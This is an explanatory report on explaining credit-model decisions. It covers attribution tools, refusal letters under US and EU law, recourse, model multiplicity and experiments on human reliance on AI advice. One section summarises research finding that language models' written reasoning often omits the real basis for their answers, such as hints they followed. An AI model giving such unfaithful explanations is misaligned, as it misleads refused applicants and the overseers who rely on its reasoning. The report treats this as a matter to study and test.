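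Tools that did well in these tests also agreed with each other more. On complex models, two SHAP tools that used positive values shared on average 1.8 of their four inputs, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping related inputs removes most of the disagreement among good tools, but their figures only partly support this. Grouping inputs by what they describe raised SHAP's agreement from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. Grouping by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but there were only four such groups, so tools would often have agreed by chance.

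The study also examined how well the tools helped lenders reduce disparities between demographic groups. Some tools correctly identified inputs that contributed to the disparities, but removing a few of those inputs made the model considerably less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

The data provider hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the reasons an applicant reads. A lender could repeat both tests on its own model, where it knows the input names.

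### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a convincing explanation of a refusal. If a separate scoring model made the decision and the language model only put the reasons into sentences, staff can check the letter against the scoring model's list of reasons. Checking is harder when the language model itself reads the application, recommends a refusal and explains its own recommendation.

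Such an explanation may not be faithful, because the model produces it as it produces any other text, by generating likely next words. Many refusals in its training data mention high debts, so "your debts are high relative to your income" is a likely sentence after a refusal, whether or not debts affected the decision. Developers often have models write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. This can improve the answer, but the text may omit some of the computation that produces the answer.

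*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the full text. The paper also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

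In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested newer "reasoning" models, trained to write long chains of thought. It gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so more detail does not indicate that an explanation is faithful.

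A loan file can also contain hints. If an earlier officer wrote "probably decline" in the notes, a language model might follow that remark but write an explanation that cites only the applicant's debts.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. The equivalent in lending would be a model that answers "yes" to both "Is applicant A riskier than B?" and "Is applicant B riskier than A?" Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

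METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can still be highly informative, particularly when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. This is a good argument for using written reasoning to monitor complicated work, but it is less reassuring for loan decisions, because a model can mark someone down for their postcode without writing out any steps.

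Later research has looked at where the omissions occur. *Lie to Me* (2026), which studies reasoning models with public weights, reviews earlier evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence between drafts and answers. A lender that keeps only the final answer may therefore discard the better evidence. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which models appeared faithful but left out key factors. That study found large differences between model families, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so a lender would have to test the model it uses and retest it after each update.

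### Using a language model's reasons in a refusal notice

A language model's own explanation of a lending decision may leave out factors that mattered or include others that made no difference, so that explanation alone can't show that the lender's stated reasons are accurate.

The lender can test the model's explanation by changing the applicant's file. Suppose the model recommends refusing our applicant in 90 of 100 runs, and its explanations always cite existing debts. (Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output can vary.) The validator removes the debts, and the model still recommends refusal in 88 of 100 runs, so the debts were apparently not the reason. The validator then restores the debts and changes only the postcode, and the refusals fall to 40. This shows that the postcode strongly affected the recommendation, although it never appeared in the explanations.

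This only works for factors that the validator thinks to test. A scorecard has a fixed list of inputs, but in a written application the applicant's name, spelling or choice of words could affect the result. It is safer to let a scoring model make the decision and use the language model only to word the reasons, which staff can check against the scoring model's own list.

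## Writing the reasons for the person refused

Once the lender has tested its reasons, it has to put them in a letter. In the earlier calculations, the missed payment and the high balances contributed most to our applicant's 24%, and removing either one would have led to approval. The short credit history contributed little, and the lender would have refused the loan even if the history had been longer. The lender could write very different letters from these results, depending on which law applies and how much it chooses to say.

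### Two letters about the same refusal

A US lender could send this under Regulation B:

> We have refused your application of 1 December 2026 for a loan of $5,000. Our principal reasons were:
>
> - a missed payment in the past 12 months
> - high balances compared with your credit limits

The lender would add its name and address, the standard notice that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending, and the separate notice that it used a credit report.

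Now suppose that the lender is in the EU, that software alone refused the loan, and that the applicant has asked for an explanation. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the lender could answer:

> Our software estimated a 24% chance that you would fall at least 90 days behind on this loan, and we refuse applications at 15% or above. Of every 100 applicants with your estimate, we expect about 24 to fall behind. The software used your income (€30,000), the loan amount (€5,000) and three facts from your credit report: a missed payment in May 2026, balances of €9,000 on limits of €10,000, and a credit history of 14 months. If everything else had stayed the same, your estimate would have been 9% without the missed payment, or 12% with balances below €8,000. We would have approved the loan in either case. With a credit history of two years, your estimate would have been 20%, and we would still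 have refused. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it and run your application again. You can also send us other information, contest the decision and ask for a member of staff to review it. The reviewer will read your whole file and can approve the loan.

The US letter leaves out the short history because it added little and made no difference to the decision. Regulation B doesn't define how large a contribution makes a reason "principal", so the lender should set a cut-off in advance and apply it to every applicant. The EU letter includes the history because the applicant must be able to understand which of their data the software used.

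The letters also differ in how specific they are. The US lender doesn't have to give dates or amounts, and the CFPB commentary would probably let it write "balances compared with credit limits" without saying that they were too high. The applicant could check the EU letter against their own bank statements. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules, gives a similar example from hiring. A candidate who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience, when the job required twelve, can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

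Only the EU letter states the score and the threshold. The CJEU treated the credit profile a company creates as personal data, which the person can obtain through the right of access, but it did not expressly require companies to disclose the threshold. A lender that wanted to keep its threshold secret could drop the percentages from the three examples and say only whether it would have approved the loan, but the applicant would then not know how far they were from approval.

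Those three examples follow the Court's suggestion that explaining how different data would affect the decision could be enough. Regulation B requires nothing similar, though participants at a 2020 CFPB event proposed adding advice on how to improve a future application, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook.

The last paragraph of the EU letter reflects the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which Regulation B does not provide. "You may appeal" would be a poor substitute because it doesn't tell the applicant what to send or whether the reviewer can change anything. Thornhill also proposes that organisations record what the reviewer considered and protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

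### Common failures

| Failure | Example | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reason | "Your score was insufficient" | The sentence would fit every refused applicant |
| Reason copied from a checklist | "Length of employment", from a lender whose model ignores it | Compare the reasons in past letters with the model's inputs and attributions |
| Advice the person can't act on | "Apply with a co-borrower", to someone who has nobody to ask | Check each change against this applicant's circumstances |
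| Advice that wouldn't change the result | "Build a longer credit history" | Make the change in the file and rerun the model, which here still gives 20% |

Checklists cause trouble when lenders use them for convenience and the real reason for a refusal isn't listed. The appendix to Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets lenders use all or part of the regulation's sample forms or design their own. The real reason is more likely to be missing from a sample form when the model uses unusual data, such as the cash flowing through a bank account. A lender whose software converts 200 inputs into 20 stock phrases should check for inputs that often have large attributions but never appear in its letters. US lenders generally have to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, so an examiner could run the same check later if the lender also kept the attributions and the model version.

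### Reasons that don't help people get the loan

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing facts about themselves. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether the usual lists of reasons help with this. They give each input a score:

responsiveness = (possible changes to the input that lead to approval) / (all possible changes to the input).

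In their example, a refused applicant is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

The researchers then trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the top four SHAP inputs for everyone the models refused. These are the results for logistic regression, as shares of the people refused:

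| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together are enough | No possible change is enough | SHAP's list has no input that is enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| German loans | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% |

For the FICO data, the 77.3% failure rate makes SHAP look worse than it is. A single change could help only 41% of the refused applicants, so even a perfect list would have failed the other 59%. SHAP's list included a useful input for 22.7% of those refused, a little over half of the people it could have helped. LIME's list did so for 7.3%, fewer than one in five of the people it could have helped. Removing inputs that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7%.

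Cheon and colleagues suggest listing the most responsive inputs instead, and withholding explanations from people whose result can't change. A US lender that did this could break the law, because it must disclose the principal reasons even when the applicant can do nothing about them. Those reasons may also reveal a mistake in the applicant's file. It would be better to give the real reasons first and the advice separately. If no realistic change would lead to approval, the lender should tell the applicant, who might otherwise spend a year on useless improvements.

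Advice also needs to include an amount and a direction. In a boosted-tree model, one refused applicant was using 99% of their credit limit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. Paying down to 66% would therefore have worked, but paying down further to 55% would not. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a *fall* of at least 581. A lender about to send such advice should fix the model, for example with the constraints described earlier.

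Some advice is sensible, but the applicant can't follow it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a refused mortgage applicant with a credit score of 662 who was borrowing alone. The paper offers this person several plans, all of which include finding a co-borrower. A lender could avoid this problem by first asking applicants which changes they could make, then calculating the plans.

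Our applicant's two realistic options are to repay a little over €1,000 of their balances or to wait until the missed payment is more than 12 months old. The lender can't promise approval, because the applicant's file or the model may have changed by then. But it could commit to approving the loan if the applicant pays down the balances within, say, 60 days and nothing else in the file gets worse.

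### A score close to the threshold

Suppose another applicant scores 15.3%. The lender could write, "Your estimate was just above our limit of 15%, so a small difference in your record could have changed our decision." This is true, and the applicant can see from it that a review is worth requesting.

Even routine maintenance of the model can reverse a decision this close. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, recalibrated models on nine public credit datasets. Recalibration made badly calibrated models agree more often about individual applicants, but it could worsen both the calibration and the agreement of models that were already well calibrated, especially if the lender had little data for the adjustment.

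*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, suggests that decision-makers could resolve ambiguity near a threshold in the person's favour. The argument carries over fairly well to lending, because approving borderline applicants costs the lender little. If the lender breaks even at a 15% risk of default, approving someone at 15.3% loses on average about 2% of what it earns on a repaid loan. Approving our applicant at 24% would lose about 60%. However, if the lender approved everyone up to 16%, people at 16.1% would become the new borderline cases. Asking borderline applicants for more evidence avoids this problem, though it takes more staff time.

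### An estimate with a wide error range

A 24% estimate expresses uncertainty about whether the applicant will default. The lender may also be uncertain about the 24% itself, perhaps because it has lent to few similar people.

*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) examines one source of this second uncertainty. The lender's data record only whether each past borrower defaulted, although many could have either repaid or defaulted. If chance had changed some of those outcomes, the lender would have built a different model from the same borrowers. In the paper's experiments, the resulting variation in predictions was much larger for some people than for others, even in large datasets.

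If the plausible range for our applicant is 20% to 28%, the whole range is above the threshold, so the refusal doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the range is 10% to 40%, the lender could write: "We have few records of borrowers like you, so this estimate is less certain than most. Recent payslips or rent records could help us reconsider." The lender should give the range only with an explanation, since a reader could easily think "10% to 40%" means their own risk will vary over time.

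Sending uncertain cases to staff can also disadvantage some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past discrimination may have left some groups with patchier credit histories, which would make predictions about them less certain. Those groups would then face more delays and requests for documents, which might itself be unlawful discrimination.

### When an equally accurate model would have approved the loan

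Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly the same overall accuracy give conflicting predictions about the same person. It follows from the Rashomon effect described earlier.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measured it for models that output probabilities. They start with the best model, *g*₀, and consider every rival *g* whose error on the training data is at most ε higher. They then calculate two numbers:

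- ambiguity, the share of people for whom *at least one* rival gives |*g*(*x*) − *g*₀(*x*)| ≥ δ
- discrepancy, the largest share of people for whom *any single* rival does so.

With ε at 1% and δ at 20 percentage points, they found the following for logistic regression:

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

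For sleep apnoea, almost everyone could get a very different estimate from some rival model, but no single rival changed the estimates of more than 1.2% of people by that much. None of these three datasets is about credit, so a lender would have to measure both rates for its own loans, and it should also measure them by group. In the rearrest data, 98% of Hispanic people could get a very different estimate from some rival, compared with 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans.

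These figures suggest that "an equally accurate model would have approved you" may be true of so many refused applicants that it tells them little. It would be more informative to say how many of the rivals would have approved the loan. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = min(rivals that approve, rivals that refuse) / (all rivals).

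Suppose our lender trains 500 rival models. If 30 of them would approve our applicant, the conflict ratio is 6%, and the refusal is fairly secure. If 240 would approve them, the ratio is 48%, and the decision depends largely on which model the lender happened to pick.

The calculation is practical because it doesn't require every possible model. On the COMPAS data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found at least some conflict for 48% of people using 500 decision trees, close to the 52% they found using the complete set of over 2 million. Their method trains each rival on a different random sample of the data, with different settings. But in some of their other experiments, a rival could be up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model, which is too large a gap to call them equally accurate. A lender should set a much stricter limit, or it will find conflict for almost every applicant.

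The researchers recommend involving humans in decisions with high conflict. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, go further by combining many models into a system that makes no prediction when the result would be arbitrary. Our lender could adopt this rule and write: "Almost half of the alternative models we tested would have approved your application, so a member of staff reviewed it before we decided."

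*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person refused by one model may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved them. The lender can reply that it had to choose some model, and that a different one would have refused other people instead. This defence is reasonable if the lender chose the model before seeing whom it would affect, but weak if it tried several and kept the one with the most convenient decisions or explanations. Cavus warns that this form of manipulation can pass ordinary audits.

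### Whether the law requires lenders to disclose uncertainty

No law described so far clearly requires a lender to tell a refused applicant about an error range or a conflicting model. Regulation B requires the lender to give the reasons for its decision, but not how confident it was. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, so a lender would have to explain a comparison between rival models only if it used that comparison to decide.

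Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act comes closer. Providers of high-risk systems must document for the authorities how accurate the system is for "specific persons" and, when appropriate, inform deployers. The researchers say that conflict ratios could help providers comply. But both provisions also mention groups of persons, so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. The information also goes to authorities and deployers, not to the applicant. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal for deployers to check conflict ratios goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

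The best argument for disclosure to applicants may come from the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles them to an explanation that covers the *risks* of the automated processing. A serious chance that the estimate is wrong for the applicant seems to be such a risk, but the directive doesn't mention error ranges or rival models.

### Trade secrets and gaming

A more useful letter also reveals more about the model. Our EU letter contains four of the eight outputs in the earlier table, so a competitor could reconstruct this toy model from a few letters. A real model has far too many combinations to reconstruct this way, but a broker with thousands of letters could still learn a lot about it.

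In the EU, the lender can't settle the conflict just by declaring the model secret. The CJEU said that companies should, where possible, communicate personal data in a way that doesn't infringe other people's rights. Examples based on the applicant's own file work well here because they show what mattered in one case without revealing the formula.

Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model by changing their inputs without becoming more likely to repay. If our applicant repays €1,500, their balances fall to 75% of their limits and they owe less. If they persuade a card company to raise their limits to €12,000, their balances also fall to 75%, but they still owe €9,000. The model would predict a 12% chance of default in both cases. If many people raised their limits instead of repaying, more than 12% of applicants given this prediction would default, and the model would no longer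 be well calibrated.

Vague reasons would reduce gaming, but they would also keep honest applicants from improving their finances or finding errors. Better options for the lender are to word the advice in terms of the amount owed ("repay at least €1,001"), have the model use total debt as well as the percentage, and verify facts that applicants could misstate, such as income. The lender can also track whether people who reapply after following its advice default as rarely as the model predicts. If they default more often, the input probably predicts reliability without causing it, and the lender should stop recommending that change.

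The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where the person reading the explanation may be a criminal testing which payments get through. A bank could tell a customer that it blocked a payment because the location was unusual, without revealing how far from home a payment has to be before the system blocks it. It could also offer the customer a quick way to confirm the payment.

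## Whether explanations help people judge when AI advice is right

Many people receive AI output as advice they are free to reject. A loan officer, for example, may be able to approve an application that the model would refuse. An explanation helps the officer if it makes them more likely to follow the advice when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly on members of the public, in online experiments with tasks such as guessing people's incomes or the prices of flats. (The next section covers professionals.)

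### Measuring reliance

Suppose people judge 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI system that is right in 80 of them. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 15 points | 15 points |
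| Score | 60 + 8 = 68 | 72 + 5 = 77 |

On a yes-or-no question, a person who rejects wrong AI advice gives the right answer, so their score is the number of times they followed right advice plus the number of times they rejected wrong advice.

Explanations raised the score by 9 points, but people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Underreliance, the share of right answers people didn't follow, fell from 25% to 10%, while overreliance, the share of wrong answers they did follow, rose from 60% to 75%. The gap between following right and wrong advice stayed at 15 percentage points, so people were no better at telling when the AI was right, and their trust was no better calibrated.

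The score went up only because this AI is usually right. If explanations make people 15 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, and the AI is right in a share *a* of the 100 cases, the score changes by

15*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 15(2*a* − 1).

People gain 9 points with an AI that is right 80% of the time, gain nothing with one that is right half the time, and lose 3 points with one that is right 40% of the time. Even the group with explanations scored less than the 80 points they would have got by following every recommendation. To beat the AI, they would have to be more selective. For example, someone who followed 72 of the 80 right recommendations and only 8 of the 20 wrong ones would score 84.

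Reliance is also harder to observe than the table suggests, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Someone who never looked at the advice and got 68 cases right could have produced the first column. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and record whether they switch. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 that used a sequence of this kind. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

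|final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|.

If someone first values a flat at $600,000, sees that the AI says $1,000,000, and settles on $800,000, the weight is 0.5.

### Models that people can see into

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read, a question an earlier section left open. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some people saw the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

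People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the readable model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary flats, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

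The researchers then added a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd combination and priced the flat far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself, and their last two experiments support this. The difference disappeared when people priced every flat themselves before seeing the model. It came back in the fourth experiment, which dropped that step, except among people warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms.

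A lender could apply this by flagging unusual applications to its officers instead of showing them every weight in the scorecard. The weights are still useful to someone with time to study them. The researchers used the model's coefficients to work out which flats it would get wrong, much as a validator would.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. If a model puts the chance of default at 24%, it predicts repayment with 76% confidence. The score is simpler than an explanation and more directly relevant to whether to follow the advice.

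Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After giving their own answer, they could switch to the AI's. Half of them saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10." People who saw these scores switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often whatever its confidence was.

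The scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their final answers more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. If the AI is unsure whether someone earns over $50,000, knowing that it is unsure does not help a person who has no better information.

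In a second experiment, people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. The chart improved neither their calibration nor their accuracy. But the experiment compared only nine people with two other groups of nine, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

In a larger study the same year, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) began by pointing out a weakness in earlier research that had found explanations helpful. In those experiments, the AI alone had done better than people with the AI's help, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores, as in the 100-case example. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

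Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On all three, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

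The format of the explanation may matter. In a pilot with 150 people, the usual explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. A version that also highlighted the words that counted against it led to less overreliance but did not raise overall accuracy. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be a list of the facts in the applicant's favour next to the facts against.

### Getting people to check the advice

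Some people may not use the content of an explanation. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested this with a prototype app that recommended meals. Thirty people saw recommendations with a real explanation, no explanation, or a "placebic" one, which looked like a reason but contained no information. A lender's placebic explanation might read, "We recommend refusal because our system has analysed this application." The placebic explanations produced about as much stated trust as the real ones. The study was small and didn't measure reliance, but it suggests that asking people how much they trust a system can't show whether its explanations are good or empty.

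In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface to make people think before they accept advice. The interface might ask people to decide before seeing the AI's answer, make them wait for it, or show it only if they ask. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply displaying explanations. But people tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leads to more mistakes. The designs were also much more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a lender could not assume they would work for every officer.

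In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed instead that people who accept wrong advice may have decided that checking it isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do unaided and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

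The 100-case example shows why the time needed to check a recommendation matters. If an officer needs 5 minutes for each check and 20 in 100 recommendations are wrong, checking all of them takes 500 minutes, or 25 minutes per mistake found. An explanation that cuts each check to 1 minute reduces this to 5 minutes per mistake. But if the model improves until only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, finding that mistake takes 100 minutes even with the faster check. A more accurate model therefore gives people less reason to look for its remaining mistakes.

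### The meta-analysis of 2024

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. In the 100-case example, the people with explanations also fall short by this standard. They score 77, which is above the 68 they got without explanations but below the AI's 80.

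The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise. Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the result. An average over such varied experiments can hide conditions in which explanations work, but it is evidence against assuming that adding an explanation will usually help.

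### Explanations written by language models

Most of the experiments described so far used bar charts, highlighted words or coefficients. Language models can now write fluent paragraphs, which may be more informative and also more persuasive. (An earlier section described how such text can misstate the model's real reasons.)

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment with 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues (2025). Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone.

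Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a panel is missing from a pattern. The participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation:

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
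|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. By contrast, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice alone made people slightly more confident, with no sign that explanations raised their confidence further.

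The most encouraging result for explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. In it, 80 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Found the right answer despite wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
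| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's own explanations, people agreed with right advice more often and also overcame wrong advice more often. This improvement on both counts, which was missing from the 100-case example, raised their accuracy well above the AI's own 60%. They still failed to overcome more than half of the wrong advice.

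Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, so one of them may be a copying error. But the difference in accuracy is large, and there is a plausible reason for it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text and notice where the argument fails.

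A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check. In a third experiment, 100 people solved such puzzles with different kinds of help. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84% of its right answers and recovered from 16% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%. These differences were not statistically significant, and the two groups received advice from different AI models, so this is weak evidence that the explanations did harm. The explanations did not improve accuracy over the answer alone.

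### Explanations that cite evidence

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a more experienced and motivated group, 23 competitive trivia players who teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always choosing the better of the two AI answers.

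When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. One team preferred a system with 80% confidence to another with 95% because the less confident system's explanation cited the question, and that system was right. But the researchers didn't assign explanations at random. The systems may have cited clues mostly on questions where the right answer was easier to recognise, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

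The study also found that players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although sound reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. Citing evidence was among the strongest predictors of both whether players chose an explanation and whether its answer was correct. A developer could exploit the preference for quotations by adding them to every explanation, whether or not they support the answer, so a citation only helps if the reader checks it.

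When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers was barely better than chance. Different developers had built the 16 systems, and a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

### Showing confidence and stating limitations

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of information about an AI that was right in 80% of cases. The study asked 272 people whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000. People were right 78.0% of the time without AI help, 79.0% when they saw only the AI's answers, and 82.5% when they also saw its confidence scores. A fourth group saw how accurate the AI was for similar individuals and was right 81.5% of the time. The last two groups did slightly better than the AI alone.

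The researchers had deliberately made the information misleading in half of the cases where the AI was wrong. We can see the effect from how each kind of information changed the odds of following the advice, compared with seeing only the answer:

| Information added | Right advice | Wrong advice, high confidence | Wrong advice, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | ×1.3 | ×1.3 | ×1.4 |
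| Confidence in this answer | ×2.1 | ×2.8 | ×0.6 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | ×2.2 | ×1.9 | ×0.6 |

(If someone follows right advice 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Doubling them to 8 to 1 means following it 89% of the time.)

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seemed to make them rely more on both right and wrong advice, by about the same amount, as explanations did in the 100-case example. However, the effect on following wrong advice was not statistically significant. Information about each case made people more selective, but it also led them to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident. A confidence score can therefore calibrate trust only if the model is well calibrated, and even then some confident answers will be wrong.

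Correcting a model's probabilities may not be enough to change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had 175 people play loan officers. Participants rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Recalibrating the model reduced the average gap between predicted and actual repayment rates from 6.4 to 0.6 percentage points, but it didn't change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its estimates. An experiment on rain forecasts with 150 people gave the same result.

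The researchers then adjusted the numbers to offset people's well-known tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Their formula would show our applicant's 76% chance of repayment as about 91%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the calibrated model's estimates more closely, but their stated trust again did not change.

This is a risky way to influence a loan officer. The 91% is not the model's estimate, so an officer who repeated it to an applicant or a court would be giving a false figure. Following the estimates more closely also does not necessarily improve decisions, since the officer should sometimes depart from them. A lender could instead write "about 76 of 100 such borrowers repay", although Nizri and colleagues did not test that wording.

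People can also be told about a system's weaknesses before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 British adults judged 15 predictions from an AI system that checks photos of skin for cancer. One group learned beforehand that blurring or rotating a photo could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared five introductions, and only this one reliably affected how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. The effect appeared mainly in comparison with the group that received the least information. Examples of good or bad predictions made little difference.

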